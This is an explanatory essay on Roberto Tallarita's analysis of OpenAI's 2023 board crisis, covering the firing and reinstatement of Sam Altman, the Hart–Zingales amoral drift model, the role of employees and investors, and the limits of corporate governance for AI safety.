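# Roberto Tallarita on OpenAI's board crisis and the limits of corporate governance

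## OpenAI's structure, the firing of Sam Altman and Tallarita's article

*AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, by Roberto Tallarita, a scholar of corporate law at Harvard Law School, appeared in Harvard Business Review on 5 December 2023. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Harvard's abstract, Tallarita draws five lessons and "one dire warning" from the episode for companies that build AI and other socially sensitive technologies.

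Corporate governance means the rules, mostly private, that divide power among a company's investors, directors and executives. Under OpenAI's unusual rules, investors who had put billions of dollars into the company had no vote on who ran it, because that power belonged to the board of a nonprofit. The board fired Altman and reversed its decision within four days. Tallarita asks whether such private rules can hold a company to a social purpose when there are strong financial incentives to abandon it, and whether they could ever be enough for a technology that might escape its makers' control.

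### Who controls an ordinary company

In an ordinary company, investors receive shares, which usually carry votes, and shareholders use those votes to elect a board of directors. The board hires a chief executive to run the business from day to day, sets the executive's pay and can dismiss the executive. The governance specialists Michael Peregrine, Robert Louthian and Charles Elson stress in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* that the law makes the board responsible for the business and that the chief executive acts as its delegate.

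Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with care and loyalty. In practice, these duties leave directors wide discretion, because judges seldom second-guess a business decision in which the directors had no personal stake. Matteo Gatti, a law professor who reviewed Tallarita's article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, says investors can accept this because managers' interests mostly align with theirs. A company that disappoints its investors struggles to raise more capital, a low share price invites a takeover by someone who will replace the management, and executives' pay tends to rise with the share price. Gatti sees no comparable pressures on managers to pursue social goals.

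A nonprofit corporation has directors and a chief executive but no owners. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified to a California jury in May 2026 that the directors owe their loyalty to the organisation's mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of their most important tasks, and that they may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Schizer was a paid expert for one side in that trial, but this part of his testimony is standard nonprofit law.

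### OpenAI's structure in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, benefits all of humanity. According to Peregrine and his co-authors, the founding premise was that a charity could develop the technology without profit incentives distorting the work. Computing power and skilled researchers turned out to cost more than a charity could raise, and in 2019 OpenAI added for-profit subsidiaries that could take investors' money.

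The nonprofit kept control, and OpenAI (2023) described it as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". This made OpenAI a mission-controlled company, one that raises money from investors while a body with a social purpose chooses its directors. Microsoft, the largest backer, had invested $13 billion, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), but had no seat on the board.

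OpenAI also capped what investors could earn. Under a hypothetical cap of ten times the investment, someone who put in $1 million could collect at most $10 million. The nonprofit in principle kept a claim on the enormous profits that AGI might bring, but its share shrank each time OpenAI sold capped shares to investors or gave them to staff. The nonprofit held all of the legal control, but by the time OpenAI gave up this structure in 2025, its share had fallen to a reported 2%, according to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

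In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders who held no equity in the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The outsiders needed at least one insider to form a majority.

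McCauley later testified that she had joined in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about a structure she understood was built to resist pressure from investors. She thought it would work only if the company's leadership kept the board informed. A part-time director with no staff of her own sees mainly what the chief executive chooses to show her, and this dependence became the central issue in the dispute.

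### From 17 to 21 November 2023

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman was leaving as chief executive and as a director. It said it had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job. The announcement contained no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and was supposed to stay at the company, but he quit the same afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*.

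Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman. According to Good Morning America, Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. McCauley testified that OpenAI's directors were hearing that the two men had been calling employees to tell them of "an evil coup".

By Monday 20 November, employees were posting online that they had signed a letter asking the board to resign. Search Engine Journal collected some of these posts, including one from an employee on a temporary work visa who had a pending green card application and a family to move to the United States. He wrote that he and many colleagues in a similar position had signed without knowing what would happen next. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

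On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, the technology executive Bret Taylor joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined the board. Microsoft received the right to send a non-voting observer. In OpenAI's published account of the return, Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee. He also thanked Microsoft's leaders for having been "ready to welcome all of us" if the effort to get him back had failed.

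No court or shareholder vote overruled the directors. Altman testified in 2026 that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* also reports that he had earlier said on a podcast that the board had the legal power to fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work". He called that "its own kind of governance failure", and the board's sympathisers agree with him on this point.

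### Why the board acted

The evidence that safety-minded directors fired Sam Altman to stop him from acting recklessly is weaker than many accounts suggest.

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's firing. The firm interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings on 8 March 2024. According to the summary, the firing resulted from a loss of trust between the previous board and Altman, and not from worries about "product safety or security", how fast OpenAI was developing its technology, its finances or what it had told investors. WilmerHale faulted the previous directors for acting hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer. It also found that they had acted within their broad discretion, though Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

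This account warrants caution, partly because the committee that oversaw the review consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had both joined the board as part of Altman's return. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman Rejoins OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024) also noted that OpenAI released the summary but kept the report private. But parts of the summary favour the directors who had left. WilmerHale concluded that their public statement of 17 November had accurately described their decision and their reasons, and Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith. A summary written only to vindicate Altman would probably have left those findings out.

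Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026 and brought out sworn testimony about Altman. Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, accused the two men of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. In a recorded deposition, McCauley described "buckets of concerns" about Altman: resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from the company's own senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Murati, who was never a director, testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Sutskever had been weighing his concerns about Altman's leadership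 for about a year before the vote, so it is unlikely that any single product decision set off the firing.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told Altman that four witnesses (Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley) had testified that he lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported. He also denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. But those claims concerned OpenAI's charitable mission, and the court did not have to decide whether the board had been right about Altman.

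Like the board's original statement and the WilmerHale summary, the testimony indicates that the directors acted because they no longer believed what Altman told them. Safety may also have played a part. McCauley connected the two when she spoke of growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board had meaningful oversight of the for-profit arm, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". At the trial, Molo asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released a model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Molo had not yet proved those facts, but a director who believed them would have had complaints about both honesty and safety, with no obvious way to separate them.

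Writers on corporate governance have often repeated the simpler explanation. Tallarita (2024), in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose*, attributed the firing to "safety concerns", eight days after OpenAI published a summary that contradicted this. His Harvard colleague Jesse Fried told Gioino in 2026 that the directors "thought that Sam Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe OpenAI", which combines both motives and is closer to McCauley's testimony. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, describes the dynamics behind the firing as still contested three years later.

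The directors' motive affects how much the episode can prove. If they had been trying to stop a dangerous product, their defeat would be a direct example of profit prevailing over safety. On the better-supported reading, the episode shows that directors with full legal authority could not keep a chief executive out once investors and staff opposed his dismissal. Most of Tallarita's argument needs only this second reading, though his rhetoric sometimes relies on the first.

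### Tallarita and his argument

Tallarita took his first law degree at the Sapienza University of Rome and worked on corporate deals for more than a decade, as an associate at Kirkland & Ellis in New York and then, from 2012 to 2017, as a partner at the Milan firm LMS. He joined Harvard in 2018 as a research fellow and later became a lecturer and associate director of its Program on Corporate Governance. Harvard Law School's *New faculty appointments for 2023* lists him among that year's new assistant professors, and a separate announcement from the school dates his appointment from 1 July, five months before the article on OpenAI appeared.

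Tallarita studies corporate purpose, the long-running debate over whether companies should serve only their shareholders or also employees, customers and society. His best-known contribution, written with his Harvard colleague Lucian Bebchuk, is *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, whose title indicates his position. He explained his reasoning in Siegenthaler (2026), an interview with the Harvard Business Law Review in *Faculty Features*. He draws on Wesley Hohfeld, an early twentieth-century legal philosopher, who argued that a legal duty exists only where someone else holds a matching right. Suppose a company can build a cheap plant that pollutes or a cleaner one that costs more. Saying that its purpose includes the environment achieves little unless a specific person has the right to sue if it builds the polluting one. Otherwise, managers have gained only a "privilege", a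 permission to do good if they choose, and Tallarita calls relying on that a risky bet.

Tallarita had already applied much the same reasoning to AI companies in the March 2024 essay, written after Musk first sued OpenAI, though he does not discuss them in the interview. Musk relied on a "founding agreement" to develop AGI for the public benefit "when applicable". Tallarita doubted that this was a contract at all and observed that, if it was, the board would decide when the public benefit applied. A more careful donor could forbid particular transactions in advance, such as selling assets to for-profit firms or granting stock options to executives, but no contract can specify whom to hire as chief executive or when to fire her. Those decisions fall to the directors. In a nonprofit, usually only a state attorney general can take directors to court for neglecting the mission, and attorneys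 general have too few staff and too much else to do. Tallarita wanted AI companies to give outsiders both the power and a strong incentive to enforce the mission, but he conceded that the design problem might have no solution.

Roberto Tallarita's Harvard Law School faculty page now lists the corporate governance of AI among his research subjects. On a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare in November 2026, he discussed the planned stock market listing of Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor with its own trust to protect its mission. According to *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), the conversation covered what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts with profit.

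Tallarita gave his fullest answer to that question in the 2023 article. Gatti's review is the more detailed guide to its reasoning, while Gavin Hinks, writing in Board Agenda, a publication for company directors, went through the lessons in order. In Hinks's account they are these:

1. A company that is serious about a social purpose cannot rely on ordinary corporate governance and has to constrain both its investors and its executives.
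2. Even a creative governance structure will struggle to contain the profit motive, a problem that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift".
3. Independence from investors and executives is not enough, because directors also need something that pushes them to pursue the social goal.
4. The best hope for private governance of AI safety is to make safety profitable.
5. AI companies should treat the composition of their boards as a top priority and seek more "cognitive distance", meaning directors whose knowledge and outlook differ from one another's and from those of the people they oversee.

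The warning is that no form of corporate governance can handle the risk of an AI catastrophe, so governments will have to.

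## How profit pressure gets around a nonprofit board

Tallarita's first two lessons together make one point, that once a company constrains its investors and executives, the profit motive will create pressure to loosen those constraints. Hart, of Harvard, and Zingales, of the University of Chicago, developed their idea of amoral drift for publicly traded companies, which OpenAI was not.

### Hart and Zingales's model

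Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, argue against Milton Friedman's view that companies should make money and leave ethics to individuals and governments. This works for charity, because a shareholder can give away her own dividends, but it fails when the same act produces both the profit and the damage. A Walmart shareholder worried about mass killings would do more good by stopping the company from selling high-capacity gun magazines than by donating her share of the profits from them to gun control.

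In the model, a founder sells her whole company to many small shareholders, and a new board then chooses between a clean and a dirty way of operating. Clean earns a profit of π_clean and does no damage. Dirty earns π_dirty and does damage d to people outside the company. Shareholder i owns a fraction α_i of the company. She puts a weight λ_i, between 0 and 1, on social surplus (profit minus damage) and the remaining weight, 1 − λ_i, on her own return. She counts damage only when she feels responsible for the decision, and only in proportion to her holding. When she votes, dirty is therefore worth this much to her:

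(1 − λ_i)α_i π_dirty + λ_i α_i(π_dirty − d) = α_i(π_dirty − λ_i d)

Clean is worth α_i π_clean. Her holding cancels out, and she votes for clean if

π_clean > π_dirty − λ_i d

The interesting case is when dirty earns more than clean, but the extra profit is smaller than the damage d, so that π_dirty > π_clean > π_dirty − d.

Suppose a company has a million shareholders with one share each. It would earn $100 million if it operated cleanly and $120 million if it operated dirty, but operating dirty would do $50 million of harm. Each shareholder would then gain $20 in profit, and her share of the harm would be $50. A shareholder who gives half weight to her share of the harm (λ = 0.5) counts it as $25, which is more than the $20 gain, so she votes clean. Anyone with a λ above 0.4 would do the same.

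Suppose a bidder who cares only about money offers every shareholder $110 a share, whether or not he ends up with a majority, and says that if he gains control he will force out the remaining holders at $105. A shareholder who expects the bid to fail should sell at $110 and buy back at $100. One who expects it to succeed should also sell, because $110 is better than $105. The harm barely affects her decision, since her one share will almost certainly not decide who wins. Even if it had a one in a thousand chance of doing so, her $25 of concern would shrink to two and a half cents. She and nearly everyone else therefore sell, and the bidder pays $110 million for a company that will earn him $120 million. Shareholders who would have voted to run the company clean have sold it to someone who will run it dirty. A board that wants to keep its job can foresee this and run the company dirty before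 a bidder takes over.

Nobody profits from buying the dirty company and cleaning it up, because a public-spirited bidder would have to pay at least $120 million for a company that would then earn $100 million. This result depends on the model's assumptions about conscience, in particular that people feel responsible only for outcomes they bring about and get no lasting satisfaction from harm they prevent. Hart and Zingales also consider shareholders who follow Kant's rule of acting only as they could wish everyone to act. In the invented example, such a shareholder would refuse to sell, because a $10 premium does not cover $25 of harm.

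Hart and Zingales did not think this model fully described American companies in 2017. They called the unrestricted takeover market "a thing of the past" because Delaware law had made it hard to squeeze out holdouts at a lower price, and takeover defences in effect forced bidders to win a vote first. They thought drift might persist where directors and fund managers wrongly believed they had a legal duty to maximise share value.

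Hart and Zingales also considered how a founder might protect a clean company. One option was a board of like-minded people who choose their own successors, much like the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. They thought this worked well in charitable foundations but less well in businesses, where it also protects incompetent managers from removal.

### Tallarita's version

Nobody could launch a hostile bid for OpenAI in 2023 because its investors had no votes to sell. Tallarita, the first scholar to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, therefore had to identify other ways profit pressure could influence the company. Gatti describes them in a review in Jotwell.

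Tallarita suggests that OpenAI's planners, who were arranging large investments, had no real incentive to draft an airtight prohibition on pursuing profit. The cap on investors' returns supports his view. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, investors including Microsoft had agreed to caps of up to one hundred times their investment. At that level, Microsoft's $13 billion could have returned $1.3 trillion before the cap took effect. Microsoft would have had much the same incentives as any other shareholder until OpenAI became one of the largest companies in the world.

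Even if someone wrote a perfect contract, Tallarita expects that the company using it would attract much less capital than rivals that are vaguer about whether investors can profit. He allows that a "waterproof solution" may exist, but Board Agenda quotes him as saying that "no corporate planner has come up with one".

OpenAI's later history fits the view that profit pressure can get around a nonprofit board. In May 2025, Altman wrote to employees that the company would replace its capped-profit arrangement with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", according to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*. OpenAI argued that donations and capped returns could not pay for developing AGI.

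But the claim is hard to test. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in early 2023, when the nonprofit had full legal control. Anthropic appears to have passed $6 billion in total investment by mid-2024, under a charter that would eventually let a trust elect most of its board. Tallarita could reply that investors accepted these limits because they judged them loose, which is probably true for OpenAI. However, if every constrained company that raises money counts as loosely constrained, no company's fundraising could be evidence against his claim.

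Hart and Zingales's analysis of competition only partly supports Tallarita. Under perfect competition in their model, falling prices can make shareholders more willing to vote for the clean option, because they would give up less profit. The result can change with only two competitors, because a clean company may lose its market to a dirty rival and prevent no harm. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do something bad that others would do anyway. The few companies building the most advanced AI are closer to the two-competitor case.

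The last route Tallarita describes, and the one that mattered in November 2023, is hiring away the company's staff. OpenAI's rules bound the company but not its employees, so Microsoft could hire Altman and whoever followed him. Tallarita likened this to "buying" OpenAI without paying its shareholders. The same weakness exists in any tightly constrained company whose talent and knowledge can be "acquired and redeployed free from these constraints".

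This closely resembles the hostile bid in the model. An employee deciding whether to follow Altman was in much the same position as a small shareholder in that bid. Her own choice would have little effect on the outcome, but she would have less reason to stay as more colleagues left.

OpenAI's other investors stood to lose from such a purchase. Fortune (2023) reported that the venture capital firms Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Thrive Capital might lose their entire investments. They also could not back a new company led by Altman if he was working inside Microsoft. Microsoft could gain whether or not Altman returned to OpenAI, but the venture firms needed him back.

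### Superstakeholders

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* accepts Tallarita's conclusion but disputes where the pressure came from. Hart and Zingales favoured letting shareholders vote on company policy, but several other protections they discussed take power away from shareholders, and OpenAI and Anthropic did the same. According to the chapter, the two companies may have solved for "the wrong variable", because superstakeholders defeated OpenAI's board. A superstakeholder is an employee or supplier who is essential to a company and also holds a large stake in its future profits.

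Employees and suppliers usually favor caution. A salaried engineer loses her job if a gamble fails and gains little if it succeeds. Shares reverse this incentive by giving her a stake in the gains. Startups give out shares because they have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them. People with scarce skills can demand the most shares, so those who could do the most damage by leaving also acquire a strong interest in profit.

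As evidence on staff, the chapter cites a sale of employees' shares to Thrive that closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. It wrongly puts the increase in the value of employees' equity at "nearly 300%". The valuation rose by about 176%, to 276% of its earlier level, and individual employees would have gained less than that if OpenAI had issued new equity in the meantime.

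The timing of the sale matters more than the percentage because many employees had a large, imminent payment at risk. An April 2026 New Yorker investigation, reproduced by Readwise, describes OpenAI as about to close the Thrive deal when the board fired Altman. The deal would have valued the company at $86 billion and let many employees cash out millions of dollars in equity. The chapter adds that outside investors were pulling out of such purchases and considering revaluing the equity at zero.

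Microsoft had power over OpenAI because it supplied computing as well as money. A substantial part of its investment is believed to have been credits for its cloud services, and Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. The chapter cites no threat by Microsoft to cut them off during the crisis, though Microsoft may not have needed to make one.

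The chapter goes too far when it calls the threat from traditional shareholders "virtually nonexistent". Thrive's founder, Josh Kushner, told the New Yorker that after hearing from Altman "we just immediately went to war". Fortune's reporter understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the employees' petition. In court in 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged that he and colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors for OpenAI and that the Microsoft group had vetoed at least two, though he described this input as suggestions, according to a WIRED report republished by AI News (2026). Investors without votes still influenced the choice of directors, and much of their leverage came from the employees' threat to leave.

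Employees wanted the old OpenAI back because of their shares, but their power came from being able to leave. A workforce paid only in salaries could have walked out just as quickly. Microsoft was not their only option. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the cash and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. Equity normally discourages people from leaving, because they may have to give some of it up. At OpenAI it stopped doing so once employees feared it was about to become worthless.

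It is less clear how well Microsoft would have paid OpenAI's employees. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team* predicted pay packages of more than $10 million for people who had spent several years at OpenAI. Employees who spoke to Business Insider were less confident. According to Wccftech's account of those interviews, Microsoft had only promised verbally to match their pay, and one employee doubted that Microsoft would make up for their lost equity.

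### Could a company pay its staff differently?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers paying employees in shares, with more shares after, say, three years if the company has met its safety goals and fewer if it has not. But whoever measured safety would largely determine everyone's pay. An outside referee would be better than the board, according to the chapter, because a board that had itself drifted from the mission could not be trusted with the job. Experience with executive pay is discouraging, since a study by Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett cited in the chapter found that executives nearly always meet the environmental and social targets their companies set. Some dangers may also take far longer than three years to appear, and few recruits would accept shares that paid out only after decades.

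Another option is to borrow from lenders who care about the mission and use the money to pay employees in cash. Legal scholars have designed two kinds of debt for this purpose. A company need not repay a "corporate social responsibility bond" if it meets its social goals. "Flexible low yield paper" carries little interest but turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, diluting everyone else's stake. In both cases, shareholders lose money if the company strays from its mission. Finding enough lenders is difficult, especially since a private company cannot sell such debt to ordinary savers.

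Neither remedy stops employees from leaving. An employee whose shares would shrink after a safety failure can join a competitor that sets no such condition, and the chapter concedes that employees who doubt the warnings about AI may do so. Strict rules therefore put a company at a disadvantage in hiring as well as in raising capital.

### Other explanations for the board's defeat

By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed the letter threatening to leave, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). A share that high is hard to attribute to one motive. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concedes that it "can only speculate" about what happened inside the company.

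Some employees pointed to money. One told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". A former employee called the threat to quit "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. These are a few anonymous accounts from a staff of several hundred, and Wccftech reports that others felt pressured to sign the open letter.

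The signers gave different reasons. According to PYMNTS, they complained that the board had provided no evidence for its allegations, and said they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". Employees writing for the public were unlikely to mention a share sale, so their silence about money is weak evidence that it didn't matter to them. But they would have written the same letter out of loyalty to Altman and anger at how the board had acted.

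InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reports that Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter. Sutskever's decision is hard to explain by money alone. He testified that he changed sides because he feared the company would otherwise be destroyed. CTech reports that his stake was worth around $7 billion by May 2026, yet he had voted for the dismissal, though he may not have foreseen how much that vote would put at risk.

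The best alternative explanation is that the directors never explained themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, drawing on Keach Hagey's reporting for the Wall Street Journal, writes in *OpenAI #12* that much of the directors' evidence had come from Murati and that they apparently kept quiet largely to protect her. When they asked her to replace Altman, they did not tell even her why they had fired him. She then turned against them, and the employees backed Altman.

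Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour the board had alleged. According to Fortune (2023), Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told employees in a memo that the firing had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Sutskever later criticised his fellow directors for rushing, being inexperienced and accepting poor legal advice.

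Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI could easily have carried on under another chief executive if events had gone differently. If he is right, the episode is evidence of one board's mistakes more than of a general weakness in nonprofit control. But he probably underrates the pressure that even a skilled board would have faced. A full explanation might have kept Murati, and perhaps many employees, on the directors' side, but Microsoft would still have been offering jobs and the Thrive sale would still have been in danger. The board's position was precarious because of money, and the directors worsened it by staying silent, but a single case cannot show which mattered more.

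Scholars have drawn different lessons from the same events. Fan and Nguyen describe a "management coup", emphasizing the role of executives. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, see both promise and limits in the structure. They have a point about the promise, since directors elected by investors would probably never have fired Altman.

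### Does the lesson depend on safety?

Testimony about the board's motives is still mixed. Toner told the court there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

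Tallarita's lesson about governance holds even if the directors were not acting for safety. In an ordinary company, shareholders who wanted Altman back could have voted the directors out. OpenAI's structure gave investors no such vote, but Altman was back within a week.

The directors could not remove a chief executive they distrusted, but this does not show that profit will defeat a board that tries to stop a profitable product for safety reasons. A specific danger may be easier to explain to employees than a loss of trust, particularly if the evidence does not come from a colleague whom the directors want to protect. Some of those 747 people might have sided with a board that showed them a dangerous model, but the events of November 2023 did not test this.

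## What would make directors serve the mission

Investors and staff can defeat directors who want to pursue a mission. Tallarita's third lesson is that even directors free from such pressure may have no particular reason to pursue the mission.

### Independence without a motive

Bebchuk and Tallarita's *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* starts from the incentives of directors in ordinary companies. According to the summary in Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), investors appoint these directors and often tie their pay to the share price, so directors put shareholders first when interests conflict. Promising to look after workers or the environment doesn't change who appoints the directors or how they are paid.

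OpenAI's 2023 structure removed both incentives for its outside directors, who held no equity and did not need investors' votes. This made them less dependent on investors but did not give them a reason to favour humanity. An outside director who neglected the mission would not have lost her seat, because the people it was meant to benefit had no votes either. That left conscience and reputation, which can be strong motives but vary from person to person, and nobody designing a board to last for decades knows who will sit on it. Fried and Reiter call such directors "agents without principals", people who act for others but answer to nobody.

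Tallarita wants mechanisms that "encourage directors to pursue the social goal", and Board Agenda reports that he suggests incentives designed around social aims and outside scrutiny of board decisions. His research gives reasons to doubt that such incentives would work. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), he and Bebchuk examined large American companies that tied their chief executives' pay to environmental and social targets. The targets covered only a few aspects of a few groups' welfare, which gave executives a reason to neglect everything else. Outsiders could seldom tell whether the targets were demanding or just a way to pay executives more.

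Paying an AI company's directors for safety would have much the same weaknesses as paying its staff for it. If directors earned a bonus for a low number of safety incidents, for instance, they could get it by defining "incident" more narrowly.

Outsiders also have difficulty scrutinizing directors. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax law and nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little. The law on public benefit corporations adds little pressure. These are for-profit companies whose directors must balance investors' returns against a stated public benefit, but Delaware's statute does not say how much weight each interest should get. Fried and Reiter point out that directors could give profit a third of the weight, or a fifth. A court would uphold their choice if they were informed, had no personal stake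 and had decided as at least one sensible person might. The law therefore lets directors serve the mission if they wish, which Hohfeld would have called a privilege.

### Making safety profitable

In his fourth lesson, Tallarita looks for a way around the problem of motive. If safe conduct earned more money than unsafe conduct, directors would not need to care about the mission. He calls this "an alliance with the profit motive" but, according to Board Agenda, is unsure whether private governance of AI safety "is achievable at all".

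The invented company described earlier earns an extra $20 million by operating dirty and does $50 million of harm. Customers could get it to operate cleanly by paying $20 million more for the clean product, but only if they could tell which product was safer and cared enough to pay the difference. A business that uses an AI model to handle its accounts will pay to avoid leaks and errors that would hurt it, but it has much less reason to pay for protection against a stranger who uses the same model to design a pathogen. Customer demand may therefore reward reliability while doing little about the harms that a mission like OpenAI's is supposed to prevent.

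Legal liability can make directors take harm to strangers into account. If courts always made the company pay for the damage, operating dirty would cost it $50 million and gain it only $20 million, so the directors would choose to operate cleanly. Some victims never sue and others cannot prove their case, but liability can still deter the company if it expects to pay more than 40% of the damage on average, because that would exceed the $20 million gain.

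This fails when the possible harm exceeds the company's value. A company worth $100 million that risks doing $10 billion of damage can lose at most $100 million, so 99% of the possible damage does not affect its calculations. Insurance could help by turning a rare, huge loss into an annual bill that is lower for safer companies. But insurers would need a reliable way to measure how dangerous each model is, and they have no history of AI catastrophes to base prices on. They would also have to offer enough cover to matter, and AI companies would need a reason, or a legal obligation, to buy it.

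Anthropic has a stronger reputation for safety than most of its rivals, so it should be among the first to benefit if caution is profitable. Fried and Reiter cite a Wall Street Journal report from February 2026 that Anthropic would stop pausing work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had released one at least as good. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly reads the company's stock market prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but thinks the rest of a proposed slowdown has to cover the whole industry. If customers paid enough for caution, Anthropic would not need its rivals to slow down too.

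### Cognitive distance

Directors who want to serve a mission still have to notice when the company is departing from it. Tallarita addresses this in his fifth lesson, on cognitive distance. Directors who think too much like one another and like the company's developers share the same blind spots, and nobody asks the questions an outsider would. But if their backgrounds are too far apart, they cannot understand one another, and a director who cannot follow a safety test has to accept the developers' account of it.

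Tallarita thinks AI companies need more distance than conventional companies. He also wants boardroom norms that "aggressively reward time commitment and robust open-minded discussion", presumably because people with different outlooks need more time to understand one another.

According to Board Agenda, Tallarita suggested that the board that fired Altman may have had too little distance because it contained so many AI experts. He thought the replacement board, which had more mainstream business people, might have the same defect. Business people may share assumptions with one another, and with executives and investors, just as AI experts do.

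His diagnosis of the first board does not fit the events very well. The directors' worst misjudgement in November 2023 was failing to foresee how employees and investors would react. During the crisis Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told them it could not be their duty "to allow the company to die". Fried and Reiter report that one director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Whatever the merits of that answer, the director who gave it had a very different outlook from the staff. The directors may have been too similar to one another and also too distant from the people they oversaw, and more distance in general would fix only the first problem.

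A more varied board also would not have had better information. McCauley complained that the directors could not trust what Altman told them, and a banker or a general would have depended on him just as much.

### OpenAI's two boards in 2026

The October 2025 restructuring left OpenAI with two boards. The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the controlling nonprofit, chooses its own members. The Foundation appoints every director of the commercial company, which is now a public benefit corporation.

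The Foundation's board is far more varied than the six-person board of 2023. Fried and Reiter list eight directors from OpenAI's website in December 2025. Altman and D'Angelo had been on the board in November 2023, and Bret Taylor was still the chair. The others were Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Zico Kolter, a computer scientist; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. In July 2026 two bank chief executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September.

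Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site critical of the company, lists only two exceptions among the 11, Kolter and Christiano. The total of 11 matches Fried and Reiter's list plus the three appointments of 2026. Kolter chairs the Foundation's safety committee, and Stokel-Walker reports that Christiano attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. Christiano had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. His appointment, about six weeks before the deadline, met a condition set by California's attorney general, and the campaign calls this "the bare minimum".

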